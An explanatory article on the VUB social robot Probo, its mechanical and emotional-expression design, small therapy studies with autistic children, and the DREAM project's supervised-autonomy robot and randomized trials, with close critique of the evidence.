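# Bram Vanderborght, the robot Probo and the ethics of robots for children

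## How Probo was designed for children in hospital, and how its design was tested

Bram Vanderborght is a professor of robotics at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). He is one of several engineers who worked on Probo, a soft green robot with a trunk. The university built it for children in hospital, and psychologists later tried it with autistic children. The work also led him into a debate about whether a machine that displays feelings misleads a child, and whether it could replace a human carer.

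Vanderborght himself trained on walking robots. According to his profile at FARI, a Brussels institute for artificial intelligence, he graduated in mechanical engineering at VUB in 2003 and completed his doctorate in May 2007 on Lucy, a two-legged robot moved by air-filled artificial muscles of adjustable stiffness. In 2006 he spent two months in Japan working on getting the humanoid robot HRP-2 to step over large obstacles, and from October 2007 to April 2010 he worked in Genoa on another humanoid, iCub. VUB made him a professor in October 2009. Between 2011 and 2016 he was also a research director at Babeș-Bolyai University in Romania, with a project on robots in therapy for autistic children. He led VUB's part in DREAM, a European project on the same subject.

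Probo is a social robot, a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gaze, facial expression or touch. *Probo, an Intelligent Huggable Robot for HRI Studies with Children* (2010), a chapter by Goris, Saldien, Vanderborght and colleagues, instead defines social robots as those that people anthropomorphize in order to interact with them. In robot-assisted therapy, a social robot takes part in exercises that a human therapist plans and supervises. The Probo engineers used the term more loosely, for robots that do the work of therapy animals. They argued that visits from animals seem to calm patients, but that animals are unpredictable and can carry diseases and allergens, so a hospital is more likely to admit a robot. Some researchers had already begun working with children with autism, a developmental condition marked by differences in social communication and by restricted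 or repetitive behaviour.

Much of this early research relied on Wizard of Oz control, in which a person, often hidden, operates a robot that appears to act by itself. The method lets researchers study how people respond to a capable robot before anyone has built one, but a good result is partly due to the operator.

### From a film to a university project

Ivan Hermans, president of the non-profit Anty Foundation, had the idea for Probo after watching the film *I, Robot*, according to Fox News' *Belgians Build Cuddly Robot to Help Sick Kids*. Nuts and Volts' *Probo is No Toy* reports that the foundation then approached VUB to propose a robot that could comfort children and explain medical procedures to them. In what became the ANTY project, VUB's robotics group worked on the mechanics and its electronics department worked on vision, hearing and speech, according to Digital Health's *Bill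 Gates backs Belgian huggable robot* (2007). A spokesperson for Anty said the main goal was to brighten children's stay in hospital. The project was also meant to give researchers a shared platform and to motivate students.

Vanderborght contributed to Probo but did not invent it. Jelle Saldien, Kristof Goris and Dirk Lefeber were the regular authors on the robotics side, and Vanderborght had joined them by September 2006, while he was still finishing his doctorate on Lucy. A conference in Brussels that month included *ANTY* (2006), an early description of the robot that listed Saldien and Goris first and Vanderborght third among its six authors. He also co-wrote a companion paper on the robot's eyes, a 2008 paper on its emotional expressions and the 2010 chapter. He was not an author of *On the Design of the Huggable Robot Probo* (Saldien, Goris and colleagues, 2008), the most detailed account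 of the mechanics.

### The body

The name Probo comes from Proboscidea, the order of elephants and mammoths. The robot resembles a mammoth but copies no living animal, which the designers hoped would avoid the "uncanny valley", Masahiro Mori's term for the discomfort that a nearly lifelike robot causes. In the biography they wrote for it, Probo lies frozen at the North Pole from the Ice Age until global warming sets it adrift towards Europe, where it helps sick children. They chose green because 95.9% of responses to that colour in an earlier study had been positive. The people in that study were college students, so the result is weak evidence of what soothes a six-year-old in hospital.

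The trunk has a more practical justification. In a small survey of children aged 10 to 13, Saldien and colleagues saw every child touch the trunk first, and most then began to play with it. A child holding the trunk faces the cameras in Probo's eyes, so the robot's software receives a clear image of the child's face, and the child can see Probo's face clearly too.

Probo's head and trunk have 20 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. The eyebrows have four, the neck, eyes, trunk and mouth have three each, and the eyelids and ears have two each. The designers adapted Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen's Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of the muscle movements in a human face, to an animal. Probo has no lower eyelids and its upper lip is fixed, but it can add gestures with its trunk and ears.

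Safety depends on compliance, a joint's ability to give way when pushed. An ordinary electric motor with gears makes a joint stiff, so it does not give way if it hits a child. Saldien and colleagues therefore put elastic parts between the motors and the joints, so that an outside push stretches the elastic instead of meeting the full resistance of the gears. This makes precise positioning harder, but they thought the trade-off worthwhile in a robot meant for hugging. Compliance was Vanderborght's own field, and the paper cites two actuators he had helped develop, but Probo did not need their more elaborate mechanisms.

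Probo's trunk, for example, has a foam core with discs along its length, and three motors wind cables that run through the discs. A child can grab and pull the trunk without getting hurt or damaging the motors. The trunk follows the child's hand, and the elastic cables pull it back into place when the child lets go.

Hard plastic covers protect Probo's machinery, with polyurethane foam over the covers and a cotton fur jacket over the foam. Staff can remove and wash the jacket before each visit. By 2010 the whole robot stood about 80 cm tall. It had microphones, a camera, touch sensors under the fur, and a touchscreen in its belly for video calls, games and explanations. It spoke in meaningless syllables so that children could follow its tone whatever their native language. Software strung the syllables together and gave them the pitch and timing of a real recording of emotional speech.

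### The operator and the emotion model

A caregiver or researcher was meant to run Probo from a computer. The operator could choose an emotion, play a stored animation or direct the robot's gaze by moving a red cube in a virtual space. The software converted the cube's position into angles for the eyes and neck, and a virtual model of the robot on the screen showed each movement. Probo also reacted to some things without the operator. Fox News reported from the unveiling that it purred when someone petted it and said "ouch" when someone punched it. Goris and colleagues called this shared control. It is not pure Wizard of Oz control, though a child could hardly have told the operator's reactions from the program's.

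The team built a map of emotions so that the operator would not have to set 20 motor positions by hand. Each emotion is a point *e* = (*v*, *a*) on a plane. The horizontal coordinate *v* is valence, how pleasant the feeling is, and the vertical one *a* is arousal, how excited it is. The neutral face is at (0, 0), and the full-strength emotions lie on a circle of radius 1 around it. An arrow from the centre to the point is enough to set the motors. Its angle α determines which emotion Probo shows, and its length *i*, from 0 to 1, determines how strongly.

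For every moving part, the designers entered a position at each of the main emotions on the circle, and the software filled in the angles between them along straight lines. It treats intensity the same way:

position = neutral position + *i* × (full-strength position at α − neutral position)

Suppose the operator wants to change Probo's expression from happy to unhappy. Happy is at 0°, the point (1, 0), and unhappy is opposite it at 180°, the point (−1, 0). Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the corners of the mouth are at +1 in the happy face, 0 in the neutral face and −1 in the unhappy face. As the point moves left through the centre, the mouth corners pass through +0.5 at (0.5, 0), reach 0 at the neutral face, and drop through −0.5 to −1. The eyelids, ears, trunk and other parts move at the same time, so the smile fades before the unhappy face forms. The operator could also move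 the point around the lower edge of the circle. Probo would then look relaxed, tired and bored on the way to unhappy, at full strength throughout.

With only two dimensions, some emotions lie close together. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they fall in the same corner of the plane. The team planned to separate them with a third dimension, "stance", which Cynthia Breazeal of MIT had already used in her robot head Kismet.

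### What people saw in the faces

Saldien, Goris, Vanderborght and Lefeber published a first test of these expressions in the proceedings of AISB (2008), a British convention on artificial intelligence. They showed pictures of the computer model, not the robot itself, to 25 children aged six to eight. For each of eight expressions, the child picked the best match from twelve line drawings of human faces, taken from a test of Kismet. A random guess would be right about 8% of the time. Fifteen adults took the same test.

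| Probo's expression | Children choosing the matching drawing | Children's most common other choice | Adults choosing the matching drawing | Adults' most common other choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 87% | mad (9%) | 81% | sad (13%) |
| Sad | 74% | stern (12%) | 88% | disgust or stern (6% each) |
| Angry | 66% | sly grin (11%) | 69% | stern (19%) |
| Disgusted | 62% | sad or stern (9% each) | 63% | stern (19%) |
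| Happy | 54% | pleased (36%) | 56% | pleased (25%) |
| Afraid | 48% | sad (15%) | 44% | sad (44%) |
| Surprised | 28% | fear (29%) | 81% | happy (13%) |
| Neutral | no such drawing | stern (40%) | no such drawing | tired (44%) |

Excluding the neutral face, the children averaged about 60% correct and the adults about 69%. The low score for happiness is a minor problem, since "pleased" was also an option and the two answers together made up 90% of the children's choices for that face. Fear is a real problem, because adults mistook the frightened face for a sad one as often as they read it correctly. The team attributed part of the children's confusion to the missing lower eyelids, without which the eyes vary less in how wide they open.

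The children and adults differed sharply on surprise, and something the team observed may explain why. The children looked for a drawing that resembled the picture, without recognizing the emotion, while some of the adults first worked out the emotion. For the children, the test therefore measured how alike two sets of pictures were more than whether they could read Probo's face. The percentages are also slightly odd, because some of the children's are 1% or 2%, which 25 single answers cannot produce, and the adults' fit sixteen people better than fifteen. The team called the study preliminary and planned a larger one in which children would look for the emotion itself.

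### Hospital plans and hospital evidence

The engineers intended Probo to entertain children on a ward, connect them with family and friends by video, and prepare them for medical procedures. To prepare a child, Probo would go through an examination with them in advance, using pictures, video and sounds and acting out the emotions. The engineers reasoned that doctors would also be able to judge pain more accurately in a less frightened child.

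They built much of the equipment for this, but searches in English and Dutch turned up no published study of Probo with hospitalized children, so the claim that it comforts them remains a design goal without published evidence. In 2010 Goris and colleagues wrote that they were testing the prototype with children under an operator's control, using a few basic behaviours such as playing animations, but they gave no results from a hospital. *Caregiver Views on Prospective Use of Robotic Care* (2022) lists Probo among robots "developed and utilized in hospitals", but describes only its purpose and no actual use. In *Socially Assistive Robots for Pain Management and Emotional Responses*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected the randomized trials of social robots in children's hospital care and found 13, with nine kinds of robot, none of them Probo. VUB itself later registered a trial on children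 undergoing needle procedures, *Using a Humanoid Robot to Distract Children With Chronic Conditions*, with a different robot.

Researchers at MIT and Boston Children's Hospital did run that test on Huggable, a robotic teddy bear from MIT built for a similar purpose. They randomly assigned 54 inpatients aged 3 to 10 to three groups, according to NEJM Clinician: 18 got the robot, 17 an animated bear on a tablet and 19 an ordinary plush bear. A child life specialist, whose job is to help children cope with hospital, spoke through the robot or the tablet from outside the room. A second specialist sat with the child.

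In *Huggable*, Jeong, Breazeal and colleagues (2017) found that children spent the most time with the robot, less with the tablet and least with the plush bear, and that those in the robot group talked the most. Movement, which an observer rated from 0 to 1, rose from 0.07 to 0.24 over a session with the robot and barely changed with the plush bear. That comparison leaves out 17 children who were too tired to move much. Boston Children's Hospital's *‘Huggable,’ a social robot for kids, eases hospital stress* adds that 93% of the children who met the robot called it fun, against 75% for the plush bear, and that the tablet's figure was close to the robot's. Wristband sensors showed no significant difference between the groups in bodily signs of stress. The researchers also excluded five of the 18 children in the robot group from the analysis because of technical faults, trouble with the wristbands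 or fear of the robot. The trial therefore supports a claim about engagement, for a robot operated by one trained professional with another beside the bed.

It is less clear whether social robots ease pain or fear in hospital. Hsu and colleagues pooled five trials and found that children with a robot rated their pain 0.89 points lower on average (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.32), but found no significant effect on anxiety. A single trial with 21 children accounted for 85% of the weight in the pain result. The review lists that trial's own finding on pain as non-significant (p = 0.758), which is hard to reconcile with the very small spread of scores that gave it so much weight. Kauppinen, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Social Robots in Relieving Children's and Adolescents' Anxiety*, looked only at care around surgery and found less anxiety after operations but little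 or no effect on pain. The two reviews drew on different sets of trials, and Hsu and colleagues gave priority to children's own ratings, whereas earlier reviews had mixed in those of observers.

Probo was first used with patients in a field other than hospital care. By January 2011, it was on loan to the psychologists at Babeș-Bolyai University, who were trying it with autistic children (AZoRobotics, 2011).

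## What small experiments with Probo found in autistic children

Probo was tried with autistic children because a robot is simpler than a person. *Research into the clinical use of social robots for children with autism*, researchportal.be's description of a VUB project that ran from 2013 to 2017, argues that human behaviour is the best model for learning social skills, but is so complex and subtle that autistic children can hardly copy it. A person says hello with a slightly different face and tone of voice each time, whereas a robot can repeat one greeting exactly until the child has learned it. The therapist can then make the exchange harder step by step. The project aimed for a robot that eases contact between child and therapist without replacing the therapist.

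VUB, which had the robot, worked with the department of clinical psychology and psychotherapy at Babeș-Bolyai University in Cluj, Romania. According to the Romanian news site eMaramures, researchers abroad built the robots, and the Cluj psychologists designed a programme for using five of them, including Probo, to treat autistic children. Vanderborght was the first of eight authors on the collaboration's first report, which he presented with engineers from Brussels and psychologists at a robotics workshop in September 2011. Ramona Simut, the second author, later ran experiments with Probo in Belgian schools for her doctorate at VUB.

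### Stories told by a therapist and by Probo

The collaboration began with Social Stories, a method Carol Gray developed in 1991. A Social Story is a short story written for an autistic person that explains a social situation and how to act in it. In *Probolino*, Cao, Pop and colleagues (2015) trace the method to the theory that autistic people tend to process details separately and have trouble combining them into an overall meaning. A story about saying thank you might describe one child handing another a toy, explain why the giver likes to hear thanks, and end with the words to say.

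To compare storytellers, the team used a single-case design, in which researchers measure each child repeatedly under different conditions and compare that child's results. Gómez-Espinosa, Moreno and Pérez-de la Cruz (2024), in *Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood*, describe an example with another robot, KASPAR. Over 20 sessions, six children played with an adult (A), then with the robot (B), and then repeated both phases (ABAB). If a behaviour improves each time the robot is introduced and drops back each time it is removed, growing older or getting used to the game is an unlikely explanation. The design works less well for teaching, because a child who has learned to say thank you will probably keep saying it whoever tells the next story.

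Vanderborght, Simut and colleagues (2012), in *Using the social robot Probo as a social story telling agent*, tested four preschoolers. The researchers wrote each child a story about a social skill that the child lacked. The skills were sharing toys, saying thank you and saying hello. The therapist told the story in some phases and Probo told it in others. The child then did a task that called for the skill, and the researchers recorded how much prompting, or help to produce the behaviour, the child needed. Needing less prompting counts as progress. To prompt a thank-you, for instance, an adult might first wait, then ask "What do you say?", and finally say the words for the child to repeat.

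The children needed less prompting after Probo told the story than after the therapist did. It is less clear how far that result extends, and the team described it more narrowly over time. In *Social Stories for Autistic Children Told by the Huggable Robot Probo*, Vanderborght, Simut and colleagues (2011) called storytelling by the robot more effective than storytelling by a human reader, without qualification. The 2012 paper limited the advantage to "specific situations". When Simut, Vanderfaeillie and colleagues (2015) summarized the result in *Children with Autism Spectrum Disorders Make a Fruit Salad with Probo*, they mentioned only one skill, saying thank you.

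Four children are also too few to show how often a robot would help. Pennington, Welch and colleagues, in *Effects of a Social Robot Prompter on the Vocal Interactions of Peers*, used a similar design with a different robot and three pairs of autistic children. Three of the children spoke more with the robot present, and two spoke more without it. Prompting is also easily biased as a measure, because the adult who gives the prompts usually knows who told the story and may wait a little longer before helping if they expect the robot to work.

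### Probo against a computer screen

In *Social robots vs. computer display*, Pop, Simut and colleagues (2013) tested whether a robot holds a child's attention simply because it is a machine, in which case a cheaper machine would do. Of 20 autistic children aged 4 to 9, they randomly assigned seven to hear Social Stories from Probo, six to get them from a computer screen and seven to a control group. They looked at behaviours including asking questions, asking for help, greeting and eye gaze, according to Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues. The children in the robot group came to use their social skills more independently than those in the computer group.

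Random assignment makes this study stronger in design than the one of four preschoolers, but the groups were tiny. In a group of seven, each child accounts for 14% of the result. The comparison was between a robot and a screen, so it doesn't show whether a clinic should prefer Probo to a therapist with a book. Pop and colleagues asked for more children, more sessions and a follow-up to see whether the effect lasted. Gómez-Espinosa and colleagues gave the study 6 points on PEDRo, an 11-item checklist of trial quality, which is the lowest score they count as good. Across the nine robot studies in their review, they found that children's behaviour generally improved in the short term, but concluded that longer studies were necessary.

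Cristina Pop and her colleagues also ran a series of single-case experiments on recognizing emotions. According to Simut and colleagues, a small group of autistic children got better at identifying sadness and happiness, with moderate to large effects. Cao and colleagues write that Probo also helped autistic children play with a brother or sister, and that such preliminary studies created "great expectancies" for robot-assisted therapy.

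### Making a fruit salad

Simut's experiments in Belgium were a more demanding test. Simut and colleagues identified three assumptions behind robot-assisted therapy: that some autistic children prefer robots to people, that a robot can draw a child into contact with others in the room, and that an interest in technology makes children more willing to take part. They considered the evidence for these assumptions questionable, and most of it came from case studies or small groups. They recruited 35 children from three schools with classes for autistic pupils, and 30 of them (27 boys and three girls, aged 5 to 8) completed the study. All had an IQ of at least 70 and had shown they could work out what an adult liked in a similar game with Lego blocks.

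Each child played once with Probo and once with an unfamiliar adult, for 15 minutes each time and 7 to 10 days apart. A computer program randomized the order. An experimenter sat beside the child and set out two plastic fruits. Probo or the adult called the child's name, turned to one fruit and said "yammy", then turned to the other and made a noise of disgust. The experimenter asked which fruit the partner liked and which one should go into the salad. The partner then looked happy if the child had chosen correctly and sad if not. They repeated this with eight pairs of fruit.

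An engineer, Greet Van de Perre, operated Probo from behind a false wall, a method called Wizard of Oz control. She watched through the camera in its head and pressed a button for each line of the script. In the printed script, nobody tells the child about an operator. Probo introduces itself, offers to sing and says that it likes fruit. At the end the experimenter takes the salad away, and Probo looks sad and groans every two seconds to give the child a chance to comfort it. If the child keeps feeding it long enough, Probo yawns and falls asleep, and the experimenter explains that it is tired.

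The researchers compared 12 measures, shown here as averages per session:

| Measure | With Probo | With the adult | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the preferred fruit (out of 8) | 7.87 | 7.97 | no |
| Respecting the preference (out of 8) | 7.93 | 7.97 | no |
| Following the partner's gaze | 9.10 | 8.53 | no |
| Anticipating behaviour | 3.33 | 3.43 | no |
| Eye contact with the partner | 32.60 | 25.73 | yes |
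| Eye contact with the experimenter | 6.10 | 7.07 | no |
| Starting joint attention with the partner | 0.63 | 0.53 | no |
| Starting joint attention with the experimenter | 1.77 | 1.27 | no |
| Failing to respond | 4.90 | 4.87 | no |
| Evading the task | 0 | 0.17 | no |
| Signs of positive emotion | 10.50 | 9.20 | no |
| Verbal utterances | 16.00 | 14.73 | no |

(Joint attention means two people attending to the same thing, for example when a child follows another's gaze or pointing. The printed table in the paper swaps the labels of the two eye-contact rows, but the text makes clear which is which.)

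The children made about 27% more eye contact with Probo than with the adult, and nothing else differed. Eye contact here meant looking at the upper part of the face for at least a second, not necessarily at the eyes. Even this result is fragile, because the study tested 12 measures. If the measures were independent and the robot affected none of them, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test (1 − 0.95¹²). The measures are related, so the true figure is somewhat different. Simut and colleagues report no correction for testing so many. Their eye-contact result corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.013, and a standard (and rather strict) correction for 12 tests would require 0.004.

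Novelty may also explain the extra eye contact. The children had spent only five minutes with Probo beforehand, and the paper acknowledges that the effect might have faded over several sessions. It cites an earlier study in which three autistic children at first preferred a robot that looked more like a robot, but lost that preference over six months.

The paper describes the two students who coded the videos as blind to the condition, meaning they did not know whether a recording showed a session with the robot or with the adult. This is hard to accept, because they had to count what the child said and so presumably heard the partner's voice too. The acknowledgements also thank two master's students for both annotating the videos and helping to run the experiments. The coders agreed well with each other, but this does not rule out bias, because they may have had the same expectations.

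The null results call for as much caution as the positive one. The children scored almost 8 out of 8 with both partners, which left the robot little room to do better, and the researchers had selected them for being good at this kind of task. The children also didn't have to read Probo's face, since the "yammy" alone gave the answer. Simut and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy. They also note that a strict script limited what the experimenter could do, which may be why Probo did not bring the child and the experimenter closer together. They write that the children smiled for longer and hugged Probo, but the coders counted how often a child showed positive emotion, not how long it lasted.

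The paper argues that equal performance is good enough, because a robot that runs the exercise frees the therapist to prompt and comfort the child. Probo saved nobody any work in this study, since it needed an engineer behind the wall and an experimenter still sat beside the child. A future robot may free the therapist in this way.

### Playing doctor

The Cluj and Brussels researchers also had children play doctor with Probo as the patient. According to Simut and colleagues' summary of a Romanian pilot, autistic children played more collaboratively with Probo than with an adult, but they started fewer verbal exchanges and were no better at the game.

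In *Can You Cure me?*, Simut, Costescu and colleagues (2016) repeated the idea in Belgium. Probo or an adult described a need, and the child had to choose the right object from four, such as a thermometer or a syringe. Children scored an average of 4.87 out of 6 with Probo and 5.00 with the adult. Collaborative play, speech, positive emotion and eye contact did not differ significantly either, so the pilot's main positive finding did not recur.

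The number of children, their ages, their average IQ and the order of their sessions all match the fruit-salad study, so these were apparently the same 30 children. That makes the eye-contact result look even weaker. In the doctor game, the average number of looks was again higher for Probo (38, against 33 for the adult), but a few children who looked at it very often pulled the average up. The median, or middle value, was 22.5 with Probo and 24.5 with the adult. The paper's summary still describes the children as more interested in and entertained by the robot, but none of its measures confirm this.

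Both Belgian papers give the same explanation for why their results were less positive than earlier ones. They suggest that positive outcomes came mostly from work led by engineers and became statistically insignificant in more controlled studies with more input from psychologists. They also mention Probo's technical limits, such as its lack of arms for pointing, and differences between the children in different studies. The doctor-game paper adds that even 30 children may have been too few to reveal a small effect. Vanderborght co-authored both papers, but his stated role in the fruit-salad study was to supervise the engineer, while Simut and Johan Vanderfaeillie of VUB's psychology department contributed to the design, analysis and writing.

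The results are more consistent than they first appear. Probo did better than a computer screen, and when 30 children played with both Probo and a person, it did about as well as the person. Simut and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same pattern, in which autistic children spoke about as much to a robot as to an adult, but more than to a computer screen. The main exception is the smallest study, of four preschoolers. None of these findings shows that a child went on to greet classmates or share toys at home.

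### What became of Probo

Skills learned in a clinic do not automatically carry over to daily life, so Cao and colleagues, with Vanderborght as last author, built Probolino, a stuffed Probo 28 cm tall with a small computer, a screen and touch sensors but no motors. Its parts cost about €100. Children could feed and wash it as a virtual pet, or follow a daily schedule that their parents had set up online and choose the right action for each activity. Their paper describes only one child playing with it, a four-year-old girl without autism who was afraid of it at first. Cao and colleagues concluded that Probolino was ready for autism therapy at home, but also wrote that its value in therapy still had to be tested.

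The full-sized Probo became the second robot in the European DREAM project. DREAM Project's *Robotic Platform* names the commercially made humanoid Nao as the main robot. It also reports that Probo's earlier studies with autistic children had all been positive and had all used Wizard of Oz control, but the studies it lists predate the Belgian experiments. Nao had already come closer to working without an operator. The review *Mapping Robots to Therapy and Educational Objectives for Children with Autism* lists eight studies with Nao, four of which ran it autonomously. The Probo experiments, published between 2011 and 2016, are early work. Larger randomized trials followed, as did the *Science Robotics* study covered in Agerpres' *UBB researchers show how to use robots in therapy for autistic children* (2026).

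## How the DREAM project built a supervised therapy robot and tested it in randomized trials

The European Commission funded DREAM from 2014 to 2019 to make therapy robots less dependent on a hidden operator. The project used the term robot-enhanced therapy for robot-assisted therapy in which the robot chooses some of its own actions under a therapist's supervision. CORDIS, the Commission's project database, lists a coordinator in Skövde, Sweden. *The DREAM Consortium*, by the DREAM Project, lists seven partners: VUB, Aldebaran Robotics (the maker of Nao), and the universities of Skövde, Babeș-Bolyai, Plymouth, Portsmouth and De Montfort. Babeș-Bolyai led the clinical work.

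*How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* (Esteban, Baxter and colleagues, 2017) describes the software. Its 24 authors included Vanderborght and Pablo Gómez Esteban, a member of his group at VUB. The team wanted the software to run on different robots, so the main program gives general instructions, such as pointing at an object, and another program converts them into joint movements for a particular robot. Probo's facial expressions already worked in a similar way.

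Nao is 58 cm tall and weighs 5 kg. It can change the colour of its eyes but cannot move its face, so the engineers designed eyebrows for it. DREAM Project reports that young children took to Nao readily, but gives no reason for not using Probo in the trials. One likely reason is that the exercises required a robot to point and make gestures for the child to copy, and Probo has no arms.

### Why the robot needed a supervisor

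In 2012, before DREAM began, Vanderborght published *Robot-Assisted Therapy for Autism Spectrum Disorders with (Partially) Autonomous Control* with Serge Thill, Cristina Pop, Tony Belpaeme and Tom Ziemke. They argued that therapy robots should be more independent, acting by themselves at least some of the time under a therapist's supervision, and should adapt to each child's needs.

Esteban and colleagues write that a robot under Wizard of Oz control needs an operator in every session and keeps no record of how the child performs, so therapists have to spend more time scoring videos afterwards. They also wanted children to have a more consistent experience.

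They also rejected full autonomy. The software would sometimes select the wrong action, and with a vulnerable child every action has to suit the aim of the therapy, the situation and the child's current state. Letting the robot learn by trial and error would not solve this, because it would make some of its errors with children. Deep learning, which finds patterns in many examples, needed more recordings of such therapy than existed.

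The team compromised on supervised autonomy, in which the robot proposes and carries out actions by itself for limited periods while a therapist can correct or stop them.

### From the cameras to the robot's next action

In the clinic, three ordinary cameras and two Kinects, Microsoft sensors that also measure depth, recorded the child at a table. *The DREAM Dataset* (Billing, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2020) explains that the team avoided wearable sensors because autistic children are often sensitive to wearing unfamiliar things. To estimate where a child is looking, the software picks the camera with the best view of the face, works out the angle of the head, finds the centres of the irises and calculates a line of sight. It also tracks the child's joints and the toys on the table.

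Some of these measurements worked better than others. In 2017 the speech recognition worked only in English, but the clinic trial took place in Romania. Billing and colleagues left facial expressions out of their published data because the readings were not reliable enough.

To interpret the measurements, the team trained software on recordings that therapists had labelled. The software estimates the probability that the child is performing each behaviour on a list. It then uses the recent history of the session to estimate how engaged and motivated the child is and how well the exercise is going. It can also report that it doesn't recognize what the child is doing.

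A controller uses these estimates to propose an action. Usually this is the next step in a script written by therapists, but if the child has lost interest, the controller may first propose something to regain their attention. The supervisor sees the proposal on a screen and has a short time to choose a different action. If the supervisor does nothing, the robot goes ahead. The team also developed a way for the robot to learn from these corrections, but did not use it in the clinic trial, where the robot's responses had to stay consistent.

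In the joint-attention exercise, Nao and the child face each other across a touchscreen that displays pictures, such as a car and a flower. At the easiest level, Nao looks at a picture, points to it and says "look". At the middle level it looks and points without speaking, and at the hardest it only looks.

Suppose the child is at the middle level and Nao points to the car. The child looks at Nao's hand, but the software estimates a probability of, say, 0.7 that the child looked at the car, and the controller proposes praise. The supervisor, a therapist sitting behind the child, notices the mistake and has Nao ask for another try. Nao points again, the child looks at the car, and the supervisor approves the praise. If the child had failed three times, another therapist at the side of the table would have given a prompt.

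Correcting the robot's praise matters because the exercises follow applied behaviour analysis, a therapy that teaches a behaviour by rewarding the child for it, so praising a wrong response teaches the child that response.

### What happens to control and responsibility

A Wizard of Oz operator starts every action, so a badly chosen one is plainly the operator's mistake. Under supervised autonomy, a therapist can also be at fault for failing to stop an action the software chose. Esteban and colleagues write that the therapist remains in full control because they can override any action before the robot performs it. But the therapist has to spot the mistake in time, while the system is meant to let them concentrate less on the robot. The engineers and the therapists who labelled the recordings also share some responsibility, since their decisions affect which mistakes occur and how long the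 supervisor has to catch them.

The seating plan made supervision harder. The supervisor sat behind the child and could not easily see the child's eyes, so presumably relied partly on the screen, which showed the software's interpretation of the child's behaviour. The therapist at the side of the table had a better view but did not operate the controls.

The system also has an alarm for technical or ethical problems that prevent the robot from acting. When the robot detects one, it switches to neutral behaviour and asks the therapist for help. The alarm cannot catch mistakes that the software does not recognise. In 2017 the team was still discussing whether therapists should overrule the robot openly or hide this from the child, for instance by using code words.

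### The randomized trials

The team first tried the exercises with Nao under Wizard of Oz control. Each child had eight sessions with the robot and eight of standard therapy, in random order. Esteban and colleagues report that children did as well or better at taking turns with the robot, and most did about equally well at joint attention with either, but the robot seemed less effective than a person for teaching imitation. Children showed both helpful and unhelpful behaviour more often with the robot.

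The main results came out in *Science Robotics* in December 2025. *Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomized trials, one in clinics and one with a simpler set-up for schools or homes. Daniel David of Babeș-Bolyai University was the first of 20 authors, who included Vanderborght and Alexandre Mazel of SoftBank Robotics (formerly Aldebaran).

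| | Clinic trial | Trial of the simpler set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 69 | 63 |
| Average age | 4.4 years | 5.9 years |
| Sessions | 12 | 5 |
| Comparison group | conventional treatment | standard treatment |
| Skills targeted | joint attention, imitation, turn-taking | joint attention, imitation, turn-taking |
| Reported result | equivalent outcomes, more engagement with the robot | equivalent outcomes |

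Byford reports in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that the clinic sessions took place twice a week. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* reports that the researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact, and that children in the trial of the simpler set-up imitated better with a robot than with a person. This imitation result differs from the one under Wizard of Oz control.

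Billing and colleagues describe in more detail what appears to be the clinic trial, which ran at three places in Romania from March 2017 to August 2018. In the comparison group, a person took Nao's place and followed the same script. Before and after treatment, the researchers gave each child the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS), a standard assessment of social behaviour and other signs of autism. They also tested the three target skills without giving feedback or prompts.

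Published accounts of this trial differ on the number of children and sessions. The registration, Babes-Bolyai University's *The Efficacy of Robot-enhanced Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders (DREAM-RCT)*, lists 70 children and eight sessions of about 45 minutes. Billing and colleagues also describe eight sessions, with an assessment before and after. David and colleagues report 69 children and 12 sessions. Assessment visits may explain the extra sessions, although their 2025 abstract describes all 12 as therapy.

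Many children also left early. The researchers randomized 70 children, but nine did not continue after the first assessment, some because they already performed too well. That left 30 in the robot group and 31 in the comparison group, and only 41 of those 61 completed all eight sessions and the final assessment. If the 69 children in the 2025 paper come from the same 70, about 40% of them did not complete the programme. How the analysis handled these children matters a great deal. A common method reuses a child's last available score, but this counts a child who left after the first assessment as unchanged, which tends to make the two groups look more alike.

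### Whether the treatments were equivalent

An ordinary statistical test is designed to detect a difference between two groups. If there is no significant difference, the treatments may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to tell them apart. To show equivalence, researchers have to choose an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. They then calculate a confidence interval, usually a 90% one, for the difference between the groups. They can call the treatments equivalent only if the whole interval falls within the margin.

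This is a demanding test for a small trial. With 69 children in two nearly equal groups, the interval extends about 0.4 standard deviations either side of the observed difference:

1.67 × √(1/35 + 1/34) ≈ 0.40

Even if both groups finished with the same average score, a simple comparison could therefore not rule out that the robot was worse by up to 0.4 standard deviations. That is roughly the gap between an average child and one who scores higher than 66% of children. Adjusting for the children's starting scores would narrow the interval. Missing data would widen it, and with only the 41 children who finished, the figure would be about 0.53.

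The team planned to test equivalence. The registration describes an equivalence design, and DREAM Project's *D2.3.2 Tasks for social robots on developing social skills* (2018) calls the study a "blinded, randomized, equivalence clinical trial". But neither the registration entry nor the abstract of the 2025 paper gives an equivalence margin, so readers can't tell from them how much worse the robot could be and still count as "equivalent". The safest reading is that the trials found no clear difference in outcomes.

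There was also no untreated group, a limitation that David and colleagues acknowledged, according to The Star. Young children change quickly and may do better on a test because they have taken it before. Many may also have been receiving other help. If both groups improved for such reasons, robot and human therapy would look equally good even if neither had any effect.

Matching applied behaviour analysis doesn't prove that the robot worked, because the good evidence for that treatment comes from much more therapy. Billing and colleagues themselves write that it must be intensive and extensive to be effective, and Esteban and colleagues mention at least 15 hours a week of professional care. Eight sessions of 45 minutes add up to six hours, and nobody can assume that the standard treatment worked at that dose.

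HealthDay (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that their results are relevant to "reducing the human workload that traditional therapies impose". The clinic set-up that Billing and colleagues describe did not reduce the number of staff. A therapist sat beside the table in both groups, and the robot group had a supervisor in place of the comparison group's human partner. The simpler set-up may have needed less work, but any saving would have to be measured directly, for example in staff hours per child.

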